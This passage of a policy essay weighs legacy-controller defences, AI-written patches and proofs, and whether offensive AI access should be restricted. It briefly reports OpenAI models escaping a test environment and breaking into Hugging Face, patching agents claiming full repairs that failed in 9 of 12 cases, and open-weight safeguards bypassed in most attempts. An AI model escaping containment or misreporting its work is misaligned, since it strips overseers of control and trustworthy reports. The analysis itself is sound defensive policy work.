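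The parts are often cheap, but an engineer has to work out which accidents are possible, and fitting the parts may require a shutdown. A limit can also be too strict. For example, a chlorine pump that is too small may not supply enough chlorine to treat unusually dirty water.

Physical limits fail when a float sticks, or when someone bypasses a switch for maintenance and forgets to restore it. To check a float switch, an assessor can lift it by hand with the PLC disconnected and see whether the pump stops. Some controllers have a key switch that blocks reprogramming until someone turns the key on site. In 2017, attackers reprogrammed safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, where staff had left the keys in the programming position.

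Each limit prevents only the accidents it was designed for. A float switch prevents an overflow but can't restart a pump that an attacker has turned off, so the owner also needs a way to keep the water flowing.

### Operating by hand

In the July 2026 attacks on US water utilities, attackers changed controllers' passwords to lock out operators, and changed the controllers' network addresses so that the rest of the system lost contact with them. Some utilities had to run their plants by hand for a sustained period and tell customers to boil their water, according to Censys' summary of the CISA alert.

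Running a waterworks by hand means sending people to open valves, start pumps at the local panel, read gauges and test the chlorine. This doesn't block any step of an attack, but it can make an outage much shorter. When attackers switched off electricity for about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, staff drove to the substations and restored supply by hand within about six hours.

A written plan for manual operation may be useless if valves have seized or the only people who knew the old procedure have retired. Staff numbers also matter, because a team that can run three sites by hand may be unable to run 30. Operators can test this by running part of the plant without its controllers for whole shifts, including a night shift. The cost is mainly overtime, and there is some risk of mistakes during the exercise.

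Staff also need a way to return to automatic control. Cheek advises owners to confirm that they have a clean backup of each controller's program. For an old controller, owners may need a spare unit and a laptop that can still run the programming software as well.

### A water utility with 40 controllers

A hypothetical water utility has 40 PLCs that nobody can patch and that execute any command they receive. Five of them, at remote pumping stations, are reachable from the internet.

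Each year there is a 10 percent chance that someone attacks those five over the internet, costing the utility $400,000. There is a 2 percent chance that someone breaks in through the office network or with a stolen remote login, and a 0.5 percent chance that someone brings in malicious code on a laptop or USB stick. Either of these last two attacks could affect all 40 PLCs and would cost $5 million. The expected loss is therefore $40,000 + $100,000 + $25,000 = $165,000 a year.

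The table adds the measures one at a time and keeps the earlier ones in place.

| Measure added | What it changes | Expected yearly loss | Yearly saving | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | $165,000 | | |
| Disconnect the five PLCs | Chance of internet attack falls from 10% to 1% | $129,000 | $36,000 | $2,000 |
| Restrict remote access | Chance of break-in through office or login falls from 2% to 1.5% | $104,000 | $25,000 | $10,000 |
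| Divide the network | Same chance falls to 0.5% | $54,000 | $50,000 | $25,000 |
| Allow only expected commands | Same chance falls to 0.3% | $44,000 | $10,000 | $8,000 |
| Filter known attacks | Same chance falls to 0.27% | $42,500 | $1,500 | $20,000 |
| Add physical limits | Losses fall from $400,000 to $300,000 and from $5 million to $2 million | $18,400 | $24,100 | $12,000 |
| Rehearse manual operation | Losses fall to $150,000 and $1 million | $9,200 | $9,200 | $6,000 |

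Disconnecting the five PLCs is the most cost-effective measure and prevents most of the incidents. The remaining 1 percent allows for a modem that is overlooked or later reconnected. But 78 percent of the expected loss remains, because attacks from inside, though rarer, can reach all 40 PLCs. A utility that reported only its number of exposed controllers would leave out this risk and appear almost fully protected.

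The filter costs far more than it saves because it stops only a tenth of the break-ins that reach it, and few reach it once the earlier measures are in place. Even if the utility had installed the filter first, it would have saved only $10,000 a year, less than the filter costs. The result would be different if attackers were already using a known flaw in these PLCs and the utility had to wait a year to divide its network.

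With every measure in place, the chance of a successful attack falls from 12.5 percent a year to about 1.8 percent, which still means a 30 percent chance of at least one over 20 years. More than half of the remaining expected loss comes from code that someone carries in, which the network measures barely address. All 40 PLCs are still as vulnerable as before, so a single mistake, such as adding a new modem, could reverse much of the reduction in risk.

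If AI tripled the chance of every kind of attack, the protected utility's expected loss would rise to $27,600 a year, and an unprotected utility's to $495,000. This assumes that AI doesn't also make the protection easier to get past, which is a fairly safe assumption for a float switch but much less so for a firewall.

### Patches written by AI

Removing the flaws would be better, and AI might make that affordable for products whose suppliers have lost interest. A model can read old code, propose a change and write tests for it, but it is hard to know whether the patch is good.

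In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) set AI agents to attack and repair software in five test environments. Four contained flaws from the researchers' own investigations, and the fifth was a variant they constructed. None of the flaws had a public fix that the models could copy. In one experiment, an attacking and a defending agent took turns on the same program. The attacker could read the defender's patch, as well as the original exploit when it was available.

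In 117 rounds, the defender moved first and changed the source code. The attacker won 115 of them. To win, the defender had to produce a program that still built, still did its job and resisted attack, so a patch that broke the program counted as a win for the attacker even if no exploit succeeded. The researchers examined only five rounds in detail, so nobody knows how many of the 115 patches an attacker got past. The rounds also continued the same sessions with the same evolving software, which makes them much weaker evidence than 117 separate trials. Still, the result shows that the defending agents rarely produced a complete repair under these conditions.

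In the same study, another exploit succeeded in 92 of the 524 test intervals (18 percent) in which the original exploit had stopped working, though some of these intervals involved unfinished patches. On a separate set of 209 publicly known flaws, three AI systems stopped the known exploit in 57 to 85 percent of cases, but that test did not include a new attack on the repaired program. Someone who checks a patch only against the original exploit will therefore overestimate how well it works. The agents' own reports were also unreliable. In 9 of the 12 cases where an agent reported completely repairing a non-public flaw, the patch did not get full marks.

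Better models will probably write better patches, and a human engineer could reject many of the bad ones. Old equipment poses other problems. Heldt and colleagues could rebuild each program and test it automatically, but the source code for a controller from the 1990s may be lost, and the software that turned it into firmware may no longer run on any computer the owner has. A bad patch is also harder to undo on a controller than on a website.

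### Proving code safe

Testing a patch can reveal errors but can't show that none remain. Formal verification can do this, within limits, by proving mathematically that the code satisfies a specification, a precise statement of what the program must or must not do. A small, trusted program called a proof checker verifies every step, so it doesn't matter whether a person or an AI wrote the proof.

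In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that Claude had written proofs for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. The work built on fuzz tests, which feed a library huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether it crashes. For 239 of these tests, Claude proved that no input under 64 megabytes would cause a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The project took a few weeks, and Claude also patched bugs it found along the way.

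The proofs apply to programs that do one thing at a time, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. They cover only the parts of each library that the tests use, and they don't rule out other kinds of bug, such as a library accepting a wrong password. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the difficult part becomes choosing the right specification and model.

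Other teams also published machine-checked proofs between September and November 2026. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how AI agents verified xv6, a small operating-system kernel. The kernel has 6,657 lines of code and the proof has about 1.6 million, or 240 for each line of code. The work found 11 bugs in the kernel and another in the model of the processor. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a team at Google DeepMind and Google verified security properties of the messaging app Signal's code for Arm processors. That proof depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that people have to trust. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof for a complete program on x86, the type of processor in most Windows PCs and therefore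 in most operator screens.

Galois' *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* suggests that if AI can write such proofs at scale, security may stop depending on a race to patch. Galois works in formal verification, so its optimism is unsurprising, but it may well be right about new software. Old equipment would benefit most from proofs about firmware that is already installed. Chaudhuri and colleagues verified Signal's code without changing it. If someone did the same for a PLC, its owner could rule out certain flaws without stopping the plant. This would first require an accurate model of the PLC's processor and hardware, which is a lot of work for a product that few people use.

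A proof doesn't remove a flaw in the firmware. Someone still has to change the code, and the owner has to go through the usual approval, testing, shutdown and installation. A proof could shorten the testing, particularly if regulators accepted it as evidence, but it can't show that the new firmware works with a particular plant's worn valves or that a hospital's scanner still produces good images. It also can't replace the manufacturer's signature that many devices require.

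If the utility with 40 PLCs received a patch with a perfect proof of correctness, installing it would take 160 hours, at four hours per PLC including safety tests, and would interrupt 40 parts of the system. The proof would confirm that the PLCs execute commands without crashing, but they would still execute any command they received, because they were designed to.

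## Deciding whether access to offensive AI must be restricted

The water utility with 40 controllers can make attacks rarer and less damaging, but it will still own 40 machines that obey any command they receive. Some people conclude from cases like this that governments and AI companies have to keep offensive AI away from attackers. Their argument has five premises:

1. Some machines with serious flaws will stay vulnerable for years, whatever their owners and suppliers do.
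2. Attackers can reach those machines and do serious harm through them.
3. AI makes such attacks much more likely than they would be with the tools attackers already have.
4. Restricting access would keep this ability from attackers for long enough to matter.
5. Owners have no other way to reduce the danger to an acceptable level.

There is good evidence that some machines will stay vulnerable, although nobody has counted them all. Some are easier for attackers to reach than others. Strangers could reach the freezers of hundreds of French supermarkets over the internet, while a controller on a well-separated network is much harder to reach. AI also helps with some attacks more than others. It removes most of the work of attacking a rare device with an undiscovered flaw but doesn't help much with guessing a weak password. The argument for restricting access therefore depends mostly on how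 long a restriction would work and on what owners could do to protect their machines without one.

The claim that access must be restricted can also refer to either a permanent or a temporary restriction. A permanent restriction would last as long as vulnerable machines stay in use, and it would be necessary only if all five premises held for that whole period. A temporary restriction is necessary if owners can make the danger acceptable by isolating or replacing equipment, but can't finish before attackers get the AI. If owners could manage without a restriction, it isn't necessary, but it can still be useful if it prevents more harm than it causes.

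People who agree on all the facts may still disagree about whether to restrict access, because the decision also depends on how much harm they consider acceptable. A town that can tolerate one day without running water each decade needs less protection than one that can't.

### How companies restrict access

A developer can restrict offensive AI but give defenders more access than the public, an approach policy researchers call differential access. It releases models with modest abilities to everyone. For riskier models, it checks who the users are and monitors what they do. It gives the most dangerous models only to a few selected defenders, who can use them on behalf of others, for example by testing a power company's network.

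Anthropic came close to the strictest form of access restriction in April 2026, when it released Claude Mythos Preview only to about 50 partners. In May, it wrote that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such a model, and that it would make models of this class generally available once it had those safeguards. Newer models have overtaken Mythos Preview, so controlling them now matters much more than keeping Mythos Preview from the public.

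Anthropic and OpenAI also vet security professionals. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lifts some safeguards against hacking for approved users doing work such as searching for vulnerabilities or attacking a client's network with permission. OpenAI offers a separate model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, which it made more permissive in June, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that in August both companies still required organisations to register before using the models best at writing exploits.

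The Chinese company Z.ai tried a much shorter restriction that month. It makes open-weight models, whose parameters (or weights) anyone can download, run and modify. Z.ai considered its new GLM-5.3 so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it delayed publishing the weights for two weeks, during which only selected security partners had access. The weights are now public, and Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* notes the company's admission that it could not control how people used or changed the model after release.

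A developer can also try to remove a dangerous ability from the model itself. If that worked, it would still limit the model after publication, when user checks and filters no longer work. But a skilled group may be able to restore the ability with further training. Z.ai more than doubled an existing model's score on one test of exploit writing just by training it further. That was a large effort by an AI company, and a criminal group would probably find it hard to match.

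The newest restriction is Anthropic's pause on the general release of new frontier models, which Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Chief executive Dario Amodei said the company's misuse classifiers, AI filters that detect harmful requests, were not yet good enough for more capable models. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, equates this pause with a six-week delay that actually applies to training the next model. The release pause has no end date and was still in force in early December.

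Anthropic and OpenAI can tighten their restrictions at any time, because customers use the models on computers the companies control. Z.ai can't do this with GLM-5.3, because it has published the model's weights. None of these practices covers accidents during a developer's own tests. This summer, for example, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

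### How far open-weight models lag behind

Attackers who can't use a restricted model can wait for an equally good open-weight model. The length of this wait is the best available measure of how much time a restriction gives defenders.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimated that the best open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). For most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

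One of the institute's two kinds of test was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or analysing software without its source code. A technically minded beginner could do the easiest 18, and the hardest eight would usually need an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

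The other test gave models a simulated network to break into. The main example imitates a company network with about 20 computers and requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Averaged over ten attempts, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks and because a model can stall for reasons other than a lack of hacking skill. The networks also had no active defenders.

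AISI cautions that open-weight models may not repeat the unusually large jump in ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. It also thinks its tests slightly underestimate open-weight models, because it made no special effort to improve their performance. The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. A full attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, which did not get as far.

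The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested GLM-5.2 separately and got a similar result. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model's hacking ability level with that of Opus 4.6.

By October, GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on a cybersecurity index kept by the research group Epoch AI. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compares it with the closed models of six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that it scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), while the leading closed models scored 171. They warn that some scores come from only a few tests.

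There is no clear sign that the gap has widened since July. Epoch's figure looks wider than AISI's, but Epoch counted back from October, while AISI compared release dates. By release date, GLM-5.3 came out in August, four to five months after the models on either side of it in the index.

The gap also depends on the task. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 was slightly better than Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 at finding flaws (84.5 percent against 83.8) but well behind at exploiting them (54.4 percent against 78). NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint assessment in July, in which AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on the same exploit benchmark. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that it scored 32.2 percent, against an average of 76.2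 for the top US models. Kimi K3 ran code of its own choosing on none of the 41 tasks, while the leading closed models did so on an average of 20.

That benchmark uses flaws in part of the Chrome browser, which Google has spent years making difficult to attack. An old controller is usually a much easier target. Forescout finished adapting its PLC exploit with Opus 4.6, and Claroty's six-dollar exploit needed only a mid-range model. GLM-5.2, which anyone has been able to download since June, does about as well as Opus 4.6 on general hacking tests, so attackers probably already have much of the ability those experiments demonstrated. Similar test scores don't prove that GLM-5.2 could do the same work on a controller, but attackers don't need a model as good as Mythos Preview to exploit many old devices.

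Safeguards built into open-weight models offer little protection. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious requests but none of its ten exploit-writing tasks, and anyone who runs the model privately can remove its refusals. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts, using simple techniques that failed against protected Claude models. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, but their result is consistent with CAISI's broader point about open-weight models.

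### Comparing the delay with the life of the equipment

Suppose an unpatchable controller will stay in use for another 15 years, and restricting access to offensive AI protects it only until open-weight models catch up. A 4-month delay would cover 2.2 percent of those 15 years, a 7-month delay 3.9 percent, and Z.ai's two-week delay about a quarter of one percent. Even with the longest of these delays, the controller would be exposed for about 96 percent of its remaining service.

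The percentages are higher for a company with controllers of different ages. If it replaces them evenly over the next 15 years with secure ones, more of the old controllers are in use during the early years. A delay of D years then covers a share of their total remaining service equal to

1 − (1 − D/15)²

For short delays, this is almost twice the share for the single controller.

| Delay before attackers get the ability | Share of one controller's remaining 15 years | Share for controllers replaced evenly over 15 years |
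|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.2% | 4.4% |
| 7 months | 3.9% | 7.6% |
| 2 years | 13.3% | 24.9% |
| 5 years | 33.3% | 55.6% |

The longer delays in the table would require restricting open-weight models too. If every developer able to build a dangerous model withheld its weights for five years, more than half of the mixed-age controllers' remaining service would be over before attackers could download such a model. A five-year delay is about as long as an ordinary replacement programme, so it would be far more valuable for old equipment than a delay of a few months.

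Such a restriction would be hard to achieve. The leading open-weight developers are Chinese, so a US law would not be enough, and one developer that refused to take part could end the delay for everyone. Axios reported in August that the Trump administration seemed to be considering ways to regulate open-weight models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants coordination with China on safety and US legislation to slow development of the most advanced AI, but considers a complete halt infeasible.

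Governments also cannot recall models that people have already downloaded. Even a perfect agreement made now would leave attackers with GLM-5.3, which they could improve with better tools and more training. The agreement could only keep them from getting a stronger model.

The value of a delay also depends on whether owners use the time to install protection. For the invented utility with 40 controllers, the expected yearly loss was $165,000 without protection and $9,200 with it. If AI tripled the chance of every attack, these losses would rise to $495,000 and $27,600. The table shows the expected losses over 15 years, excluding the cost of protection, if a restriction removes the whole effect of AI while it lasts and the protection in the second row takes seven months to install.

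| | No restriction | Seven-month delay | Restriction for 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility never protects itself | $7.43 million | $7.23 million | $2.48 million |
| Utility protects itself within seven months | $0.69 million | $0.49 million | $0.23 million |

The seven-month delay saves $192,500 in either case, because it prevents seven months of additional attacks on unprotected equipment. That is less than 3 percent of the unprotected utility's losses but 28 percent of the protected utility's. Protection without any restriction saves about $6.7 million, or 35 times as much as the delay. The longer restriction saves a protected utility about $460,000 over 15 years, compared with nearly $5 million for an unprotected one.

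These results depend heavily on the assumption that AI triples the number of attacks. If attackers can already get most of that increase from open-weight models, a new restriction saves only part of these amounts.

### The case for restriction

Supporters of restriction can accept these calculations and still point out that most owners are unlike the utility that protects itself in seven months. In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) call the others trailing-edge organisations, which depend on old software, have too few security staff and install patches slowly. Murphy and Stone cite a British government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing updates within two weeks, and only 40 percent had adopted two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login.

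According to Murphy and Stone, many of these organisations have avoided attack because there are far more vulnerable targets than people able to attack them. Skilled people can often earn a good living legally, and the risk of arrest deters some of the rest. Spending little on security may therefore have been a reasonable risk for a small company, especially since its customers bore part of the harm from any attack. AI reduces the human work in each attack, so attackers can go after targets that were not worth their time before.

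For example, suppose an attack on a small waterworks takes a criminal 40 hours, worth $100 each, and has a 2 percent chance of producing a ransom of $100,000. The attack costs $4,000 and earns $2,000 on average, so a criminal who thinks only about money will choose another target. If AI reduces the work to 4 hours, the attack costs $400 plus a small amount for the AI, and it becomes profitable even though nothing about the waterworks has changed. Since the waterworks has never suffered such an attack, its managers may see no reason to spend more on protection until one happens.

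Restricting access could keep attacks like this unprofitable, but only if criminals can't make them profitable with the models still available to them. If an open-weight model reduced the work to 15 hours, the attack would cost about $1,500 and still make money. Withholding a better model would then keep the criminal's costs higher without preventing the attack. The argument that restriction reduces the number of attackers therefore depends heavily on which models people can already download.

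Another argument for restriction is that some attacks on physical equipment cause harm that nobody can reverse, such as a missed operation, spoiled food or an explosion. With ordinary software, companies can often recover from attacks that happen before they patch it. The risk of irreversible harm justifies doing more to prevent attacks, including some restrictions that turn out to have been unnecessary.

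A delay also gives owners time to take equipment off the internet. A few months were enough to secure most of the exposed water-plant screens, but the results of general warnings about Rockwell controllers were less certain. A delay therefore helps far more if an agency uses the time to identify and contact the owners of exposed equipment than if it only publishes advice.

Restriction may be most valuable for abilities that attackers can't yet get from AI. Reliably planning a specific accident at an unfamiliar chemical plant may be one of them. A developer that found this ability in a model before release could withhold it while no open-weight model had it. It's too late to do the same for the ability to write a simple exploit for a refrigeration controller.

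SecureWorld's *Alert* quotes a commentator, Gallagher, who expects cheap open-weight tools to do more damage to industrial equipment than to office networks, because owners often don't know what equipment they have and rarely patch it. Gallagher seems right about the equipment's weakness, but those tools are already available, so this is a stronger reason to isolate the equipment quickly than to restrict the next closed model.

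### The case that restriction is unnecessary

Attackers can already do a lot of harm without the best AI. The people who spoiled the food in French supermarkets got in through weak passwords, and many industrial controllers accept commands from anyone who can reach them. Axios reported in June that researchers could find many of the same bugs without models like Mythos. If ordinary tools are enough, restricting access to stronger ones leaves most of the danger in place.

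Open-weight models can also exploit flaws that suppliers have just fixed. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for Firefox that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. For about $1,000 of computing, the model identified the flaws and produced attacks on six recent releases. Firefox users were exposed only until the next update, but an abandoned product with the same flaw would stay exposed because it no longer gets updates.

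In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that criminals could run a capable public model privately and use it at many stages of an attack, including breaking in, staying hidden and spreading through a network. On this view, governments that focus on who may use Mythos are addressing the less urgent problem.

The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed only 3 of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was still Irregular's best recorded result for an open-weight model. Complex attacks on guarded networks are therefore harder for such models than many warnings imply, but this is little reassurance to owners of exposed equipment such as freezers.

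Supporters of restriction reply that people who say existing tools suffice are usually thinking of experts, who can correct the AI's mistakes. A stronger model might need no correction, and would then let beginners do what now requires a specialist. In AISI's tests, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both simulated network attacks from beginning to end. Experiments in which experts directed older models may therefore underestimate how many more people could carry out attacks with a new one.

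This is a good reply, but it is still an untested prediction about beginners, and the people running those network tests were not beginners attacking real equipment. A laboratory trial could test it by giving some beginners an open-weight model and others the restricted one. If both groups succeeded equally often, old equipment would be little reason to restrict the stronger model.

Opponents can also argue that isolation works without patches and usually reduces the danger more than delaying attackers does. The example of the utility supports this. Supporters of restriction can answer that owners who are too slow to patch will often be too slow to isolate. Each argument is right about some owners. A utility with competent staff or outside help doesn't need restriction for long. A small company that never hears the warnings won't isolate its systems, but it benefits from restriction without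 doing anything, until attackers get an equally good model elsewhere.

Murphy and Stone expect many more attacks on such companies and recommend ways for the companies and governments to improve defences. Better defences would still help after a restriction ended, and would also help against attackers who use no AI.

Restricting access also hinders defenders. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced tools, and that a few companies with closed models should not control them. Z.ai had a commercial reason to argue this, but at least one incident supports its argument. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's models, safeguards on leading US models blocked its requests for help, so it used GLM-5.2 instead.

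With vetting, a security professional can register and get fewer refusals from the model, which may be enough for a large company with its own security team. It works less well for a rural hospital or a waterworks with four employees, which may have nobody qualified to use the model. These owners would gain more if developers gave access to equipment manufacturers and security contractors who would use the model for them. Even then, finding more flaws in a discontinued controller helps the owner only if someone can isolate or replace the controller, or write a patch for it.

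How much a restriction burdens legitimate users depends on its form. Blocking requests to attack real systems, with exceptions for vetted defenders, may burden them little. A ban on publishing capable open-weight models would burden them much more, because people also use these models to keep sensitive data on their own computers and to do safety research. Supporters of such a ban should have to show that it brings a proportionally larger benefit.

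### What an assessor needs to know

An assessor should begin with a specific group of machines. "Legacy equipment" is too broad, since it includes both an old label printer and a safety controller at a chemical plant. For each group, the assessor needs to know how many machines remain unpatched and when the last one will leave service. A machine that will get a patch at next year's shutdown requires a much shorter restriction than one that will stay vulnerable until 2041.

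The assessor then has to find out how many of those machines attackers can reach, including through the office network and remote logins, and how long owners would realistically need to isolate them. A plan to isolate them in six months, for example, should identify the people and money needed. The results of similar past campaigns are better evidence than the plan.

The assessor should next estimate the possible harm with physical limits and manual operation in place, counting losses to customers and neighbours as well as to the owner. Someone with the authority to do so then has to decide how much harm is acceptable, because "necessary" has no clear meaning until that limit is set.

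The assessor also needs to test what attackers can do with models they can already download, and compare that with what they could do with the model under consideration. Only the difference counts in favour of restriction. Restriction delays attackers until people outside it can get an equally capable model. The best current estimate is that open-weight models catch up 4 to 7 months after a closed model's release, so the remaining delay is shorter if the closed model has already been out for a while.

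The assessor can then compare three situations: the equipment as it is now, the equipment after isolation, and the isolated equipment with the stronger AI freely available. If the harm in the last situation is acceptable and owners can isolate their equipment before attackers get the AI, restriction isn't required, although it may still be useful. If owners need more time, a temporary restriction is necessary, provided it delays attackers long enough for owners to finish. If the delay is too short, owners have to protect the equipment another way, such as by disconnecting it until the work is done.

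Suppose a regulator accepts an expected loss of up to $200,000 a year at the utility with 40 controllers. Without protection, the utility's expected loss is $165,000, which is within the limit, but it would rise to $495,000 if attackers had the stronger AI. With protection, it would be only $27,600 even if attackers had that AI. Access to the AI therefore must be restricted for the seven months it takes to protect the utility, and the restriction can end afterwards. If the regulator accepts only $50,000, the unprotected utility is already over the limit. It then has to protect itself as soon as possible whatever AI companies do, and restriction can only limit the additional danger until that work is done.

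Permanent restriction is necessary only if the harm would stay unacceptable after every practical protection, and only if the restriction could last as long as the machine. For a chemical plant that could explode, has an old safety controller and will run for another 15 years, a delay of a few months is far too short. If isolation and physical limits can't make the plant acceptably safe, its owner should replace the controller or stop the process that depends on it, because no existing restriction on AI will last that long.
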